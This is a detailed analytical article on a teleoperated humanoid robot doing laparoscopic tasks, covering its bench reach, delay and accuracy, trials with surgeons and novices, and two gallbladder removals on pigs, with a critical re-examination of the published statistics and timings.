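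The robot's own movement has a similar effect. Unlike a da Vinci, which stands on a heavy base, the humanoid stood on two feet beside the table, and its base drifted slightly during the operations. The software records the port's position relative to the robot's body, so the stored position becomes wrong when the body shifts, even if the pig has not moved. Small rotations matter most. In a later set-up from the same laboratory, the ports were about 43 cm from the centre of the robot's base, and at that distance a turn of half a degree would put the stored position out by nearly 4 mm.

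The team smoothed the estimated port positions over time so that a sudden jump would not jerk the instrument. Smoothing cannot correct a lasting drift, so the team had to stop and recalibrate when the drift became large. A da Vinci's linkage fixes the pivot mechanically, so its computer does not have to keep estimating where the port is.

### Replacing the hand-held instrument

Some of the same researchers, including Liang, Liu and Yip, have since tried removing the source of much of this complexity. In *DASH*, Wickenhiser, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) built two adapters that let a G1 carry motor-driven da Vinci instruments, one for the older Classic instruments and one for those of the current Xi. Each adapter weighs less than half a kilogram with an instrument in it, well within the arm's rated load.

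Small discs at the base of the da Vinci instrument pull cables that run to its tip. Four motors in the adapter turn these discs, so the robot no longer has to bend the tip by tilting a handle against the port. The robot's arm positions the instrument, and the adapter's motors turn the wrist and work the jaws. A radio tag identifies each instrument, and the software loads its dimensions. In bench tests, changing an instrument took three to five seconds on average.

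The port equation also becomes simpler, because the adapter holds the shaft rigidly. If *L* is the length of the shaft and *h* is the depth inside the body, the point *L* − *h* along the shaft must be at the port. The surgeon's commands determine *h*, so the calculation now explicitly includes the changing depth. Wickenhiser and colleagues report a delay of about 20 milliseconds between hand and tip, compared with 156 for the system with hand-held tools. This suggests that those tools caused much of the delay, though the software also changed.

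A rigidly held shaft cannot swing to follow the port, as the hand-held instrument's hinged shaft could, so if the computer has the wrong position for the port, the robot pushes the shaft sideways against the abdominal wall. Wickenhiser and colleagues required the shaft to stay within a circle 10 mm across at the pivot. It did so in their tests, but those tests did not include an abdominal wall that moved with breathing.

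The change also weakens the argument that a humanoid could work with the instruments a hospital already has, because a hospital without a da Vinci has no da Vinci instruments. The adapter's makers had to work out how the Xi's discs move the tip, because this information was not public. They have not yet tested the adapter in a complete surgical task, under sterile conditions or with a surgeon at the controls.

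## Bench measurements of reach, delay and accuracy

Before operating on the pigs, Liang and colleagues tested how far the instrument tip could reach, how quickly the robot followed the operator's hand, and how accurately the tip traced simple shapes. They worked out the reach in simulation and measured the delay and accuracy on a real G1.

### Reach

An instrument that pivots at a port can reach a roughly cone-shaped space with its point at the port. To estimate the size of this space, the team ran a program that checked a dense grid of possible hand positions. The program kept each position that the robot's joints could reach without exceeding their limits or causing a collision, and calculated where the instrument's tip would be. The team repeated this for many port positions in front of the robot.

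For comparison, the team modelled the reach of the da Vinci Research Kit as a cone with a rounded base. The volume of such a cone is

V = (2π/3) r³ (1 − cos(θ/2))

where r is its depth and θ is the angle at its point. With a depth of 20 cm and an angle of 100 degrees, this comes to 5,985 cubic centimetres, or about six litres. The G1 could reach a similar volume for only some port positions. At a given height, the volume shrank as the port moved closer to the robot's torso. Liang and colleagues conclude that surgeons would have to adapt the standard port positions for a humanoid.

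Six litres is more than most keyhole operations need. The paper cites design studies that found an angle of 60 to 90 degrees and a working distance of 10 to 20 cm enough for most tasks. By the same formula, those ranges give a volume of about 0.28 to 4.9 litres.

Volume is also a crude measure, because a robot may be able to reach a large space but not the gallbladder, or not from the right direction. Zhang and colleagues later ran more informative simulations. They took a digital model of a man 180 cm tall, placed the ports where surgeons would for a da Vinci, and marked out the space each instrument would have to work in. They then placed two simulated humanoids beside the patient and tested 10,000 combinations of tip position and direction at each port.

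The simplest way to place the robots was to line up the middle of their arms' range with the average position of the instrument handles. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a program that searched for the best place for the robot to stand and the best angle for mounting each instrument on its hand. The table gives the G1's results, with the range across the ports. Sleeve gastrectomy is the removal of a large part of the stomach.

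| Operation | Space needed at each port (cm³) | Reached with simple placement | Reached with best placement and mounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 392–532 | 70–84% | 88–91% |
| Groin hernia repair | 865–874 | 61–78% | 87–94% |
| Sleeve gastrectomy | 2,290–3,009 | 36–52% | 68–78% |

Gallbladder removal needs less than a tenth of the research kit's six-litre workspace at each port, but with simple placement the G1 still missed 16 to 30% of the combinations. Where the robot stands and how it holds the tool therefore matter a lot, even for a small operation. The percentages don't show whether the missed combinations are at the edge of the workspace or right beside the cystic duct.

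Zhang and colleagues call their figures an "optimistic upper bound", partly because they did not check whether the two robots would get in each other's way. They also assumed instruments with powered wrists, fixed rigidly to the robot's hands. The hand-held instruments in the pig operations probably reduced the reach further, because the robot had to use some of its wrist movement to tilt their handles.

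Liang and colleagues suggest trying human-sized humanoids. They attribute some of the G1's limited reach to its compact build, although the arm-span figures they cite make it seem smaller than it is. Longer arms made only a modest difference in Zhang and colleagues' simulations. The taller Unitree H1-2, which has 0.69 m arms, reached 90 to 97% of the combinations for gallbladder removal with the best placement, but it did slightly worse than the G1 for hernia repair.

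### Delay

To measure the delay, the team filmed the operator's hand and the robot at 120 frames per second. The robot's movements lagged the hand's by about 156 milliseconds (ms). The computer's control loop accounted for about 24 ms of this, including 11 ms to work out where the robot's wrist had to go. The paper does not break down the other 132 ms, which presumably went on passing messages between machines and getting the robot's joints to move.

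At a tip speed of 20 mm per second, a delay of 156 ms puts the robot about 3 mm behind the surgeon's hand. At 5 mm per second, the gap is less than 1 mm. The gap closes when the hand stops, but the tip can overshoot its target. At 20 mm per second, a surgeon who waits to see the tip reach the target before stopping has already commanded another 3 mm of movement, and human reaction time adds more. The surgeon can avoid this by moving slowly or pausing often, but this makes the operation longer.

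Liang and colleagues write that a delay below 150 ms is generally considered desirable for surgical robots. They cite *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability via brain activity* (Ichihara and Miura, 2025), where that number has a different meaning. In that study, eight students with no surgical experience stitched a simulated bowel with delays of 0 to 300 ms, while sensors on the scalp measured activity in a part of the brain that helps coordinate hand and eye. The researchers had to discard one student's data.

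The students' stitches became less accurate as the delay rose from 0 to 100 ms. Activity on the left side of the brain, which controls the right hand, fell only when the delay exceeded 150 ms. Ichihara and Miura think this is when the students noticed that their control had worsened and began to pause for the picture to catch up. If so, accuracy suffers at delays well below the roughly 150 ms at which people become aware of them. The researchers advise caution at these shorter delays.

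A larger experiment also found effects below 150 ms. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, 34 people with different levels of surgical experience did four tasks with a surgical robot while the researchers added delays. Participants were slower with 70 ms of added delay than with none, did about as well at 100 ms as at 70 ms, and slowed further as the delay grew beyond that. With up to 100 ms of added delay, people who had used surgical robots before still matched or beat less experienced people working with no added delay.

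The San Diego robot's delay was 156 ms, which exceeded the 150 ms mark by less than the time between two frames of the team's camera. More importantly, the measurement stopped at the robot, so it excluded the time the laparoscopic camera took to capture the movement and the headset took to display it. Intuitive's *Problem Solver* puts this step at under 16 ms for the da Vinci. Liang and colleagues describe their video as low-latency but give no figure, so the full delay between the surgeon moving a hand and seeing the result was longer than 156 ms by an unknown amount.

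The paper also points out that remotely controlled humanoids commonly have delays of hundreds of milliseconds. It cites *ExtremControl* (2026), which estimated delays of about 180 to more than 700 ms for ten earlier systems from their published videos. But *ExtremControl* mainly presented a much faster system, which moved a G1 with a delay of 54 ms using wired motion capture and 64 ms using a wireless headset. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HuMiT*, later reported a median delay of 65 ms on the same model of robot. Neither system had to steer an instrument through a port, but both show that a G1 can respond much faster than it did in San Diego.

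*ExtremControl* traces much of the usual delay to the commands that the joints receive. The controller sets the turning force at each joint as follows:

force = *k*₁ (target angle − actual angle) + *k*₂ (*η* × target speed − actual speed)

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ set how strongly the joint corrects its angle and its speed. Many systems send only a target angle, which is the same as setting *η* to zero. The second term then resists all movement, including the movement the operator wants, so the joint lags behind its target. For slow movements the lag is about 2(1 − *η*)/*ω*, where *ω* depends on how stiffly the controller holds the joint. Sending a target speed as well cut the delay by about 70 ms. Liang and colleagues do not say which kind of command they used, so a missing target speed is only a possible cause of their delay.

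The delay of about 20 ms with the later da Vinci adapter is an average of three measurements by Wickenhiser and colleagues: 26 ms for up-and-down movements, 12 ms for left and right, and 19 ms for forwards and back. Their camera recorded 120 frames per second, so the shortest delay lasted less than two frames and the exact values are uncertain. The drop from 156 ms is far too large to be a timing error.

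The calculation saved by replacing the hand-held tools cannot by itself explain the drop in delay, because it was part of a loop that took only 24 ms. Wickenhiser and colleagues probably also improved how the software commanded the robot, or measured the delay differently.

UC San Diego says the team is working on the delay as it explores operations over longer distances, where the network would add more delay.

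### Accuracy

For the accuracy test, the team programmed the instrument tip to follow straight lines 100 mm long and flat circles 80 mm across while the shaft pivoted at a fixed point. Cameras tracked a reflective marker on the tip. The team ran each shape three times.

The team measured the shape of each path, not the distance between the tip and its intended position at each moment. Measuring that distance requires the cameras and the robot to share one set of coordinates, and the team decided that aligning them would introduce its own errors.

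For the lines, the team used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to fit a straight line to the recorded points. The points' root-mean-square (RMS) deviation from that line was 1.30 mm. The RMS deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, so it gives extra weight to large errors.

This figure measures how straight the path was, but not whether it was in the right place. A perfectly straight path 10 mm to one side of the intended one, or pointing in the wrong direction, would have a deviation of zero. The figure also leaves out errors of length. The lines were about 94 mm long instead of 100 mm, a shortfall several times the reported deviation.

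The circle test was stricter in that it counted errors in the circle's size, though not in its position. The team fitted a flat plane to the points, found the centre that best fitted a circle of the commanded 40 mm radius, and measured how far each point's distance from that centre differed from 40 mm. The RMS deviation was 10.40 mm, about a quarter of the radius. The tip kept to the flat plane much better, with a deviation of 1.23 mm.

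Most of the circle error was an error of size. Wickenhiser and colleagues report that the earlier system, when commanded to draw a circle of 40 mm radius, drew one of 49.83 mm on average over three trials. If these are the same trials, or close to them, it is possible to separate the two kinds of error:

(total error)² ≈ (size error)² + (roundness error)²

10.40² ≈ 9.83² + 3.4²

The circle's radius was nearly 10 mm too large, and its shape was out of round by about 3.4 mm. This shape error alone was more than twice the deviation of the straight lines.

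Liang and colleagues give two main causes of error. The manufacturer does not publish the dimensions of its instruments, so the team had to measure the shaft and linkages by hand, and any measurement error carried over into the calculation. The camera's estimates of the position and angle of the markers at the port could also be wrong, and the lever effect could enlarge those errors at the tip.

A wrong length can easily produce an error of this size. The instrument in the earlier worked example has a 35 cm shaft, with 20 cm between the handle and the port, so its tip moves 0.75 mm for every 1 mm of handle movement. If the true distance to the port is 18 cm, the tip moves 0.94 mm, and every sideways movement comes out about 26% too large. But a single error of this kind should enlarge lines as well as circles, and the lines came out short. The direction or depth of the movement may also have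 mattered. The paper does not give these details or test the suspected causes one at a time.

A result with the later adapter partly supports the team's explanation. Using da Vinci instruments, a G1 commanded to draw a circle of 40 mm radius drew one of 41.45 mm, an error of about 4%. This suggests that the robot's arm was not the main source of the earlier error. The result does not separate the tool's effect from the port's, because the adapter also removed the need for a port to hold the shaft in place.

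The errors were fairly consistent across trials. The radius of the oversized circle varied by only about 1 mm, so the team might have corrected much of the error by measuring it and adjusting the software. The correction would be harder to maintain in an animal, because breathing moves the port and pulling on tissue loads the arm and the shaft. The bench test did not include that load.

Liang and colleagues compare their results with an accuracy of about 1 mm for clinical robots. The source for that figure, *Comparing the accuracy of the da Vinci Xi and da Vinci Si* (Ferguson, Pitt and colleagues, 2020), tested how accurately the robots' position in space could be known. The Xi's average error could be less than 1 mm, while the older Si was accurate only if nobody moved the joints that staff use to set up its arms. The humanoid's 1.30 mm figure does not measure position accuracy, so the comparison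 makes the humanoid look better than it should.

Ferguson and colleagues also note that a robot under a surgeon's control does not need absolute accuracy, unlike one that moves automatically or follows a scan. The surgeon can see the tip and correct its position. But each movement of the surgeon's hand does need to produce the expected movement of the tip. The San Diego system fell short of this on the bench, where the tip moved about a quarter too far on the circles and 6% too little on the lines.

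## Trials with surgeons and novices on training tasks

A person watching the instrument tip can correct for some of the robot's delay and tracking error, so the team also measured how well people performed tasks with the humanoid in two comparisons on training boards. In one, novices and surgeons moved rubber rings using the humanoid, the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) and their own hands. In the other, surgeons moved small blocks using the humanoid, a da Vinci Xi and their own hands. Participants practised for about five minutes on each platform and used the platforms in random order, so that practice did not always favour the same one.

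### Moving rings

*LapSurgie*, by Liang and colleagues, introduced the ring task and describes it in detail. The board has four pegs in a square, 40 mm apart, with rubber rings on two of them. The participant lifts a ring with one instrument, passes it to the other instrument and puts it on the opposite peg, then does the same with the second ring. After the five minutes of practice, each participant did the task twice before the recorded trials began.

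Twelve novices and six surgeons took part in the version reported in the pig study. Each trial has a penalty score, called the weighted error, and lower scores are better.

| | Humanoid | dVRK | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted error, everyone | 4.53 | 4.59 | 7.03 |
| Weighted error, novices | 5.49 | 5.00 | 7.91 |
| Weighted error, surgeons | 2.61 | 3.77 | 5.26 |
| Time in seconds, everyone | 74.7 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
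| Time in seconds, novices | 89.2 | 45.4 | 75.4 |
| Time in seconds, surgeons | 45.5 | 38.3 | 41.8 |

People made fewer errors with the humanoid than by hand (p = 0.014). If the two were equally good, a gap this large would turn up by chance in about 1.4% of such experiments. People were slower on average with the humanoid than by hand, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.19). They were clearly slower with the humanoid than with the dVRK. For the novices, the p-value for that comparison was the smallest the team's test can give with twelve people, so all twelve must have been slower on the humanoid.

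The humanoid and the dVRK had almost the same average error (p = 0.92), but this does not show that they are equally accurate. A high p-value means only that the experiment failed to find a difference, and with 18 people whose results varied a lot, it could have missed a fairly large one. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 1.3 points either side of zero, so the humanoid's true error could be over a quarter higher or lower than the dVRK's. The team tested only whether the platforms differed. To show that they were equally accurate, it would have had to decide in advance how big a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval fell within that limit.

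The near-tie also arose because novices did slightly worse on the humanoid than on the dVRK, while surgeons did better. There were twice as many novices as surgeons, so the two differences almost exactly cancelled out.

The kinds of error also differed. This table gives the penalty for each kind and the average number per person across all of that person's trials on a platform.

| Error | Penalty | Humanoid | dVRK | By hand |
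|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to pick up a ring | 2 | 5.44 | 3.17 | 6.11 |
| Stretching a ring on a peg | 2 | 2.39 | 0.78 | 5.17 |
| Stretching a ring while passing it | 4 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Dropping a ring | 5 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Hitting a peg, the board or the other tool | 3 | 3.33 | 7.44 | 7.17 |

People also received a three-point penalty for knocking the straws that held the rings above the board, but this was rare on every platform.

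People using the humanoid dropped four times as many rings as people using the dVRK, stretched three times as many on the pegs and missed more pick-ups. They made up for this with fewer than half as many collisions. If collisions are left out, the humanoid's penalty is roughly double the dVRK's. Collisions matter in surgery, so the team was right to count them, but the tie depends on how much weight it gave them. Humanoid users may have had fewer collisions only because they moved more slowly.

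### Old data and new surgeons

The novices' results first appeared in *LapSurgie*, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2025. The averages and standard deviations in the two papers are identical to two decimal places. The pig study's ring comparison therefore reuses the twelve novices from *LapSurgie* and adds more surgeons to that paper's two.

The two papers also give different numbers of recorded trials per platform, eight in *LapSurgie* and six in the pig study. The error counts are consistent with a mixture of the two. Multiplying the humanoid's error counts by their penalties gives about 34 points per person. At 4.53 points a trial, that is about seven and a half trials. Novices probably did eight trials and most of the surgeons six.

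*LapSurgie* concluded that the humanoid was "significantly outperforming manual operation", but the difference in error was not statistically significant for either the novices (p = 0.091) or the surgeons (p = 0.109). It became significant only with the extra surgeons in the pig study, which tested novices and surgeons together.

The six surgeons in the pig study were also faster on the humanoid, averaging 45.5 seconds compared with 66.8 for the original two. If the six include the original two, the other four averaged about 35 seconds, which is faster than the group was by hand or with the dVRK. With so few surgeons, either unusual skill among these four or later improvements to the system could explain the difference.

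*LapSurgie* also called the dVRK the "current gold standard", but the dVRK's hardware is old, and a surgeon buying a robot today would compare the humanoid with a newer system. The team used a newer system in its other comparison.

### Moving blocks

Peg transfer is the first of five hand-skills tasks in the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery (FLS), a programme that trainee general surgeons in the United States must pass. The participant picks up six small rubber objects one at a time, passes each from one instrument to the other and places it on a peg on the far side of the board, then moves all six back. The team chose this task partly because it requires more varied wrist movements than the ring task.

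Eight junior and five senior surgeons took part. The team counted drops, unintended collisions and failed pick-ups as errors. It also combined time and errors into a score out of 100.

| | Humanoid | da Vinci Xi | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds, everyone | 560 | 118 | 878 |
| Time in seconds, junior surgeons | 765 | 147 | 1,234 |
| Time in seconds, senior surgeons | 273 | 78 | 450 |
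| Errors, everyone | 6.3 | 1.3 | 17.5 |
| Errors, junior surgeons | 8.7 | 1.6 | 24.8 |
| Errors, senior surgeons | 2.8 | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Score, everyone | 85 | 98 | 70 |

The da Vinci was by far the best on every measure. The humanoid took nearly five times as long on average across all participants, and three and a half times as long for senior surgeons. The averages for all participants are rough because a few people were extremely slow. The standard deviation on the humanoid was 596 seconds, which is larger than the average time. The senior surgeons' times were much more consistent, so they are a better guide.

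Some results are missing from these averages. With all thirteen surgeons included, the average time by hand would be about 930 seconds. The published average of 878 seconds matches six junior and five senior surgeons, and the averages for the two robots match seven junior and five senior surgeons. The team says it calculated its scores from "valid trials", so it probably excluded some. If the missing junior surgeons gave up on the hand-held tools, the average by hand is too favourable to those tools.

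The statistical tests seem to use the eleven surgeons who had results on all three platforms. All eleven were faster on the da Vinci than on the humanoid and made fewer errors with the humanoid than by hand. On average, they were 290 seconds faster with the humanoid than by hand, with a 95% confidence interval of 54 to 527 seconds. The five senior surgeons averaged 177 seconds faster with the humanoid than by hand, but the interval ran from 557 seconds faster to 203 seconds slower. Five people are too few to show whether the humanoid helps experienced surgeons work faster with these tools.

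The humanoid looks much worse in peg transfer than in the ring task, which the team attributes to its being compared with the Xi, a more mature machine than the dVRK used in the ring task. The times support this explanation. A ring trial involves two transfers and a peg-transfer trial twelve. On the humanoid, surgeons took about 23 seconds per transfer in the ring task, and senior surgeons took about the same in peg transfer. Transfers took about 19 seconds on the dVRK and between six and seven on the Xi. The groups and objects were different, so this is only a rough check, but the humanoid seems to have worked at much the same speed in both tasks.

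These results contradict Shanglei Liu's claim in UC San Diego's announcement that an operation with a remotely controlled humanoid is "just as precise" as one with a surgical robot. The ring task gives the claim some support, but only in comparison with old hardware. In peg transfer, surgeons made nearly five times as many errors with the humanoid as with the da Vinci, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004).

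### How the score narrows the gap

The humanoid's times were not close to the da Vinci's, but its score was fairly close, at 85 against 98, because of the way the team calculated the score.

The usual FLS formula starts at 300 and subtracts the time in seconds and ten points for each error. Iwabuchi, Okata and colleagues (2025), in *Initial adaptation and surgical performance of the hinotori™ robotic system*, used it to compare a Japanese surgical robot with ordinary keyhole tools, counting dropped or untransferred blocks as errors. In San Diego, many trials with the humanoid and the hand-held tools took longer than 300 seconds, so this formula would have given negative scores. The team replaced it with

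S = 100 × [1 − ½ (t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min) − ½ (e − e_min) / (e_max − e_min)]

Here t is the time and e is the number of errors in a trial. The minimum and maximum values come from all trials on all three platforms. A trial with the fastest time and the fewest errors would score 100, and one with the slowest time and the most errors would score zero.

Giving errors half the weight is reasonable. *Beyond task time*, a study of automated measurement in FLS tasks, reports that the usual score tracks time almost perfectly and that error penalties barely affect it. The problem is the range of times and error counts. The averages in the pig study imply that the slowest trial took about 2,630 seconds (nearly 44 minutes) longer than the fastest, and that the most error-prone trial had about 63 more errors than the cleanest. The slowest and most error-prone trials almost certainly came from junior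 surgeons working by hand.

With a range that wide, a surgeon loses one point for every 53 seconds and about 0.8 of a point for every error. The senior surgeons scored 93.6 on the humanoid and 98.7 on the da Vinci. They were on average 195 seconds slower on the humanoid, which lowered their score by 3.7 points, and their extra errors lowered it by another 1.4. Under the usual formula, with all the team's errors counted, the same averages give about −1 for the humanoid and 212 for the da Vinci.

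The score also depends on people outside the comparison between the robots. If the slowest person working by hand had taken 1,000 seconds longer, the senior surgeons' 195 seconds would have lowered their score by 2.7 points instead of 3.7, with no change in either robot's performance. The times and error counts are better evidence than the score for comparing the robots.

### Workload

The five senior surgeons also rated how demanding each platform was, using a questionnaire modelled on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard set of questions about workload. The ratings appear to use the same 1-to-10 scale as those in the earlier *LapSurgie* trials.

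| | Humanoid | da Vinci Xi | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.4 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Physical demand | 4.4 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| Time pressure | 4.0 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Effort | 5.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Frustration | 4.2 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Own performance (higher is better) | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

The platforms rank in the same order on every line, and that order matches the times and errors. The surgeons inevitably knew which platform they were using and gave their ratings after seeing how well they had done, so the ratings are not fully independent evidence. The ratings for the hand-held tools are still striking, because senior surgeons do keyhole surgery by hand as part of their job and would not normally call moving six rubber blocks close to the limit of what they can manage.

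Participants in the two comparisons complained about the humanoid's delay and short reach, and found its controls less intuitive than the da Vinci's. This fits poorly with the statement in UC San Diego's announcement that controlling a humanoid "feels more natural, especially for those not trained on specialized systems". The *LapSurgie* participants, most of whom had no surgical training, rated the humanoid slightly more demanding than the dVRK. The humanoid did feel easier than the hand-held instruments, and the researchers may have meant that comparison.

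### What "by hand" meant

When participants worked by hand, they used the same kind of wristed instrument that the humanoid held, not the straight tools that most surgeons use. *LapSurgie* describes the wrist movements as "very difficult to use without extensive training", and participants had five minutes of training.

In *Data Based Self Study Guidelines for the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery Examination*, Cassera, Zheng and Swanstrom analysed 1,048 peg-transfer tests that fifth-year trainee surgeons took in 2010. The average time was 84 seconds, with a standard deviation of 31. The senior surgeons in San Diego took 450 seconds by hand, more than five times as long. It is very unlikely that they were worse surgeons than the trainees, because they had the wrong tools for a fair test of their skill.

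The target for trainees is even stricter, and comes from SAGES, the American surgical society that developed the test. Its *Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2014) sets a time of 48 seconds with no block dropped out of view. Complete beginners need 57 attempts on average to reach this standard reliably. But even on their first attempt with ordinary tools, beginners are much faster than the San Diego surgeons were by hand. In *Learning curve of surgical novices using the single-port platform SymphonX*, students took 299 seconds on their first try with a conventional set-up and 208 seconds on their third.

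A German trial comes closest to showing what the San Diego comparison left out, because it used the same brand of wristed instrument. Bereuter, Ceron Malpica and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of learning curves and cross-over effects using articulating laparoscopic instruments*, randomly assigned 53 medical students in Dresden to train with either straight or wristed tools. The students practiced peg transfer for up to 30 minutes in each of three sessions, then took a test with each type of tool.

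| Training | Tool in the test | Median time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 83 |
| Wristed | Wristed | 167 |
| Straight | Wristed | 413 |

One passage of the article gives 109 seconds instead of 83 for students who trained and tested with straight tools, but the pattern is the same either way. Students who switched from straight to wristed tools took about four or five times as long, moved the instruments more than three times as far and dropped more blocks. Their workload score rose from 42 to 131.

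The humanoid beat the San Diego surgeons at a task with wristed tools, which the surgeons had barely learned to use. Their years of experience were with straight tools, so they were in much the same position as the students who switched. The senior surgeons averaged 450 seconds, close to the students' 413.

After at most an hour and a half of practice on the task, students in Dresden took a median of 167 seconds to do peg transfer by hand with wristed instruments. Senior surgeons in San Diego took an average of 273 seconds to do it through the humanoid. The exact gap means little, because it compares a median with an average and the instruments had different tips. But someone who wants to use these instruments may do better to practise with them by hand for an afternoon than to operate them through a humanoid. More practice would presumably help with the humanoid too, but nobody has published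 a learning curve for it.

The wristed tools were a sensible choice for isolating what the robot and its software add, because the humanoid held the same kind of instrument. The robot and software seem to help beginners a good deal, since the computer takes over the awkward job of combining the handle's tilt with the reversed movement at the port. The team's results support that conclusion, but they do not show that a surgeon would do better with a humanoid than with ordinary keyhole tools, because nobody in either comparison used ordinary tools. Including them would have needed only another set of trials in the same training box.

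A robot is also far from certain to win such a comparison. Iwabuchi and colleagues asked ten children's surgeons who knew keyhole surgery well, but had little or no experience of robots, to do peg transfer in a small box that imitated a baby's abdomen. They scored no better with the purpose-built Japanese robot (167.5 points in the first round) than with conventional tools (174 points), although the robot caused fewer collisions between instruments. If a purpose-built machine gives no immediate advantage on this task, a slower humanoid probably wouldn't either.

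Wrists may not help much with peg transfer, because a straight tool can easily reach all the blocks. *Laparoscopy training of novices with complex curved instruments using 2D- and 3D-visualization* reports a smaller difference of the same kind, with trained novices taking 50 seconds with straight instruments and 65 with curved ones. The wristed tools and the humanoid might do relatively better on a task with more difficult angles, such as stitching.

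### A rigid box

The humanoid and the hand-held tools both worked through holes in a training box, which kept each pivot point still. A patient's abdominal wall can move, and when it does, part of the handle's tilt moves the shaft sideways and the tip bends less than the software calculates. A da Vinci does not rely on the port in this way, so the box probably made the humanoid's performance look closer to the da Vinci's than it would in an abdomen.

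Neither task measured how hard people gripped or pulled, although the ring task penalised visible stretching. *Beyond task time* found no correlation between peak gripping force and either time or the usual FLS score. A surgeon can therefore move rubber blocks quickly and cleanly while squeezing hard enough to damage the bowel or a bile duct.

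## The two operations on live pigs

The live operations were harder than the work in the training box because the abdominal wall holding the ports moved with each breath and the tissue could tear and bleed. The team worked in the university's surgical simulation centre. Its operating rooms have standard equipment for keyhole and robotic surgery, so the surgeons could have taken over by hand if the robot had failed.

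### Preparing the pig and placing the robot

A veterinarian anaesthetised each pig, and staff at the centre helped clean and drape it. Senior surgeons and clinical fellows (qualified surgeons in further training) then opened a way into the abdomen and placed four ports, arranged as they would be for a conventional surgical robot. Liang and colleagues had concluded from their simulations that a humanoid would need different port positions, so this arrangement may have worsened the humanoid's trouble with reach.

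The team located the ports with the robot's head camera, stood the robot in a safety harness beside the table, and lined up its instruments with the ports. Surgeons and engineers had to do this together, repeatedly adjusting the robot's position and its instruments' direction and range of motion. UC San Diego's announcement lists the large team needed to set up a specialised robot as a drawback of such machines, but the humanoid had a similar drawback here because its setup required engineers as well as surgeons.

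One senior surgeon sat at the console and controlled two instruments, one on each of the robot's hands. The bedside assistant, either another senior surgeon or a fellow with experience of keyhole surgery, pointed the camera, held tissue aside, wiped the lens and adjusted the instruments. Cockerill explains that on a da Vinci, one of the robot's arms holds the camera and the surgeon guides it from the console. The surgeon in San Diego therefore depended more on the assistant than a da Vinci surgeon would.

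### From the first grip to the last attachment

The table gives the published times in minutes and seconds, plus an added line for the sum of the four steps. A "deployment" is any occasion when the team recalibrated the robot or moved it relative to the ports.

| | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|
| Start of robot's work to start of dissection | 4:31 | 2:12 |
| Start of dissection to critical view of safety | 15:42 | 6:19 |
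| Critical view to last clip | 4:04 | 3:19 |
| Freeing the gallbladder from the liver | 31:58 | 23:08 |
| Sum of these four steps | 56:15 | 34:58 |
| Active console time, as published | 56:15 | 31:59 |
| Robot deployments | 8 | 4 |
| Major pauses (over 3 minutes) | 2 | 3 |
| Minor pauses (under 1 minute) | 7 | 4 |

The surgeon used the robot to grasp the gallbladder and pull it taut, then cleared the triangle around the cystic duct and artery until the critical view of safety was complete. Surgeons are most likely to mistake one duct for another during this step, which the robot completed in both operations. The team itself judged that the view was good enough, but it also published video of the operations, so other surgeons can judge it themselves.

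People then closed the duct and artery by hand, since no clip applier would fit the robot. The team moved only one of the robot's arms aside instead of taking the whole robot away from the table, which saved time when the surgeon went back to the console. Liang and colleagues do not say who placed the clips, but it was probably the bedside assistant.

The missing clip applier counts against the claim that a humanoid can use a hospital's existing tools, because it is one of the most ordinary tools in this operation. In practice, the G1 could use only tools that fitted the team's mount.

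Liang and colleagues also credit the robot with some work done by people at the bedside. They list the clipping among the steps whose speed highlights "the system's fidelity and precise instrument control", but a person did that step with a hand-held tool, so its speed doesn't show how well the robot performed.

The surgeon then returned to the robot and separated the gallbladder from the liver. This was the longest step, taking 57% of the summed time in the first operation and 66% in the second. Timing stopped when the gallbladder came free, so the figures exclude removing it from the body and closing the cuts.

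Liang and colleagues report no major complications in the first operation and do not mention any minor ones. In the second, some bile spilled and the liver bed, the raw surface under the gallbladder, bled. They call both minor but give no volumes. The team dealt with both using suction and electric cautery. Surgeons working by hand also spill bile at times.

Little of this reached the public. UC San Diego's announcement calls both operations successful and mentions neither the bleeding nor the bile. Cockerill reports the bleeding, which the team quickly stopped, but does not mention the bile. The Next Web writes that the team taught the robot "to hold a scalpel", but the robot used wristed forceps, and surgeons had already made the cuts in the skin.

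### A total that does not add up

In the first operation, the times for the four steps add up to the published active console time of 56:15. In the second, they add up to 34:58, almost three minutes more than the published total of 31:59.

The hand clipping may explain this. Liang and colleagues define active console time as time in which the surgeon directly moved instruments with the robot, so clipping by hand should not count. However, the first total matches only if the clipping is included. If the second total leaves it out, that total should be 31:39, which differs from the published figure by one digit. The team may have counted the clipping in the first operation but not the second, and also made a small arithmetic error. Alternatively, the surgeon may have kept hold of the gallbladder with the robot's other arm while the assistant placed the clips, in which case some of the clipping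 time was console time.

Whatever the cause, the error makes the second operation look slightly better than it was. This table compares the two operations on each possible basis.

| Basis | First operation | Second operation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 56:15 | 31:59 | 43% |
| All four steps | 56:15 | 34:58 | 38% |
| Three steps, without clipping | 52:11 | 31:39 | 39% |

The second operation was much faster by any of these measures. The difference between the measures matters more for anyone quoting "32 minutes" as the time the robot took to remove a gallbladder. That figure is too low even for the steps in the table, and it excludes all pauses.

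### How long the operations really took

UC San Diego was more candid about time in its announcement than Liang and colleagues were in their paper. The university said the team had to recalibrate the robots several times, so the operations took "much longer" than with existing surgical robots. Liang and colleagues write that active console time was efficient. Both statements can be true, because active console time doesn't include periods when the robot is stopped.

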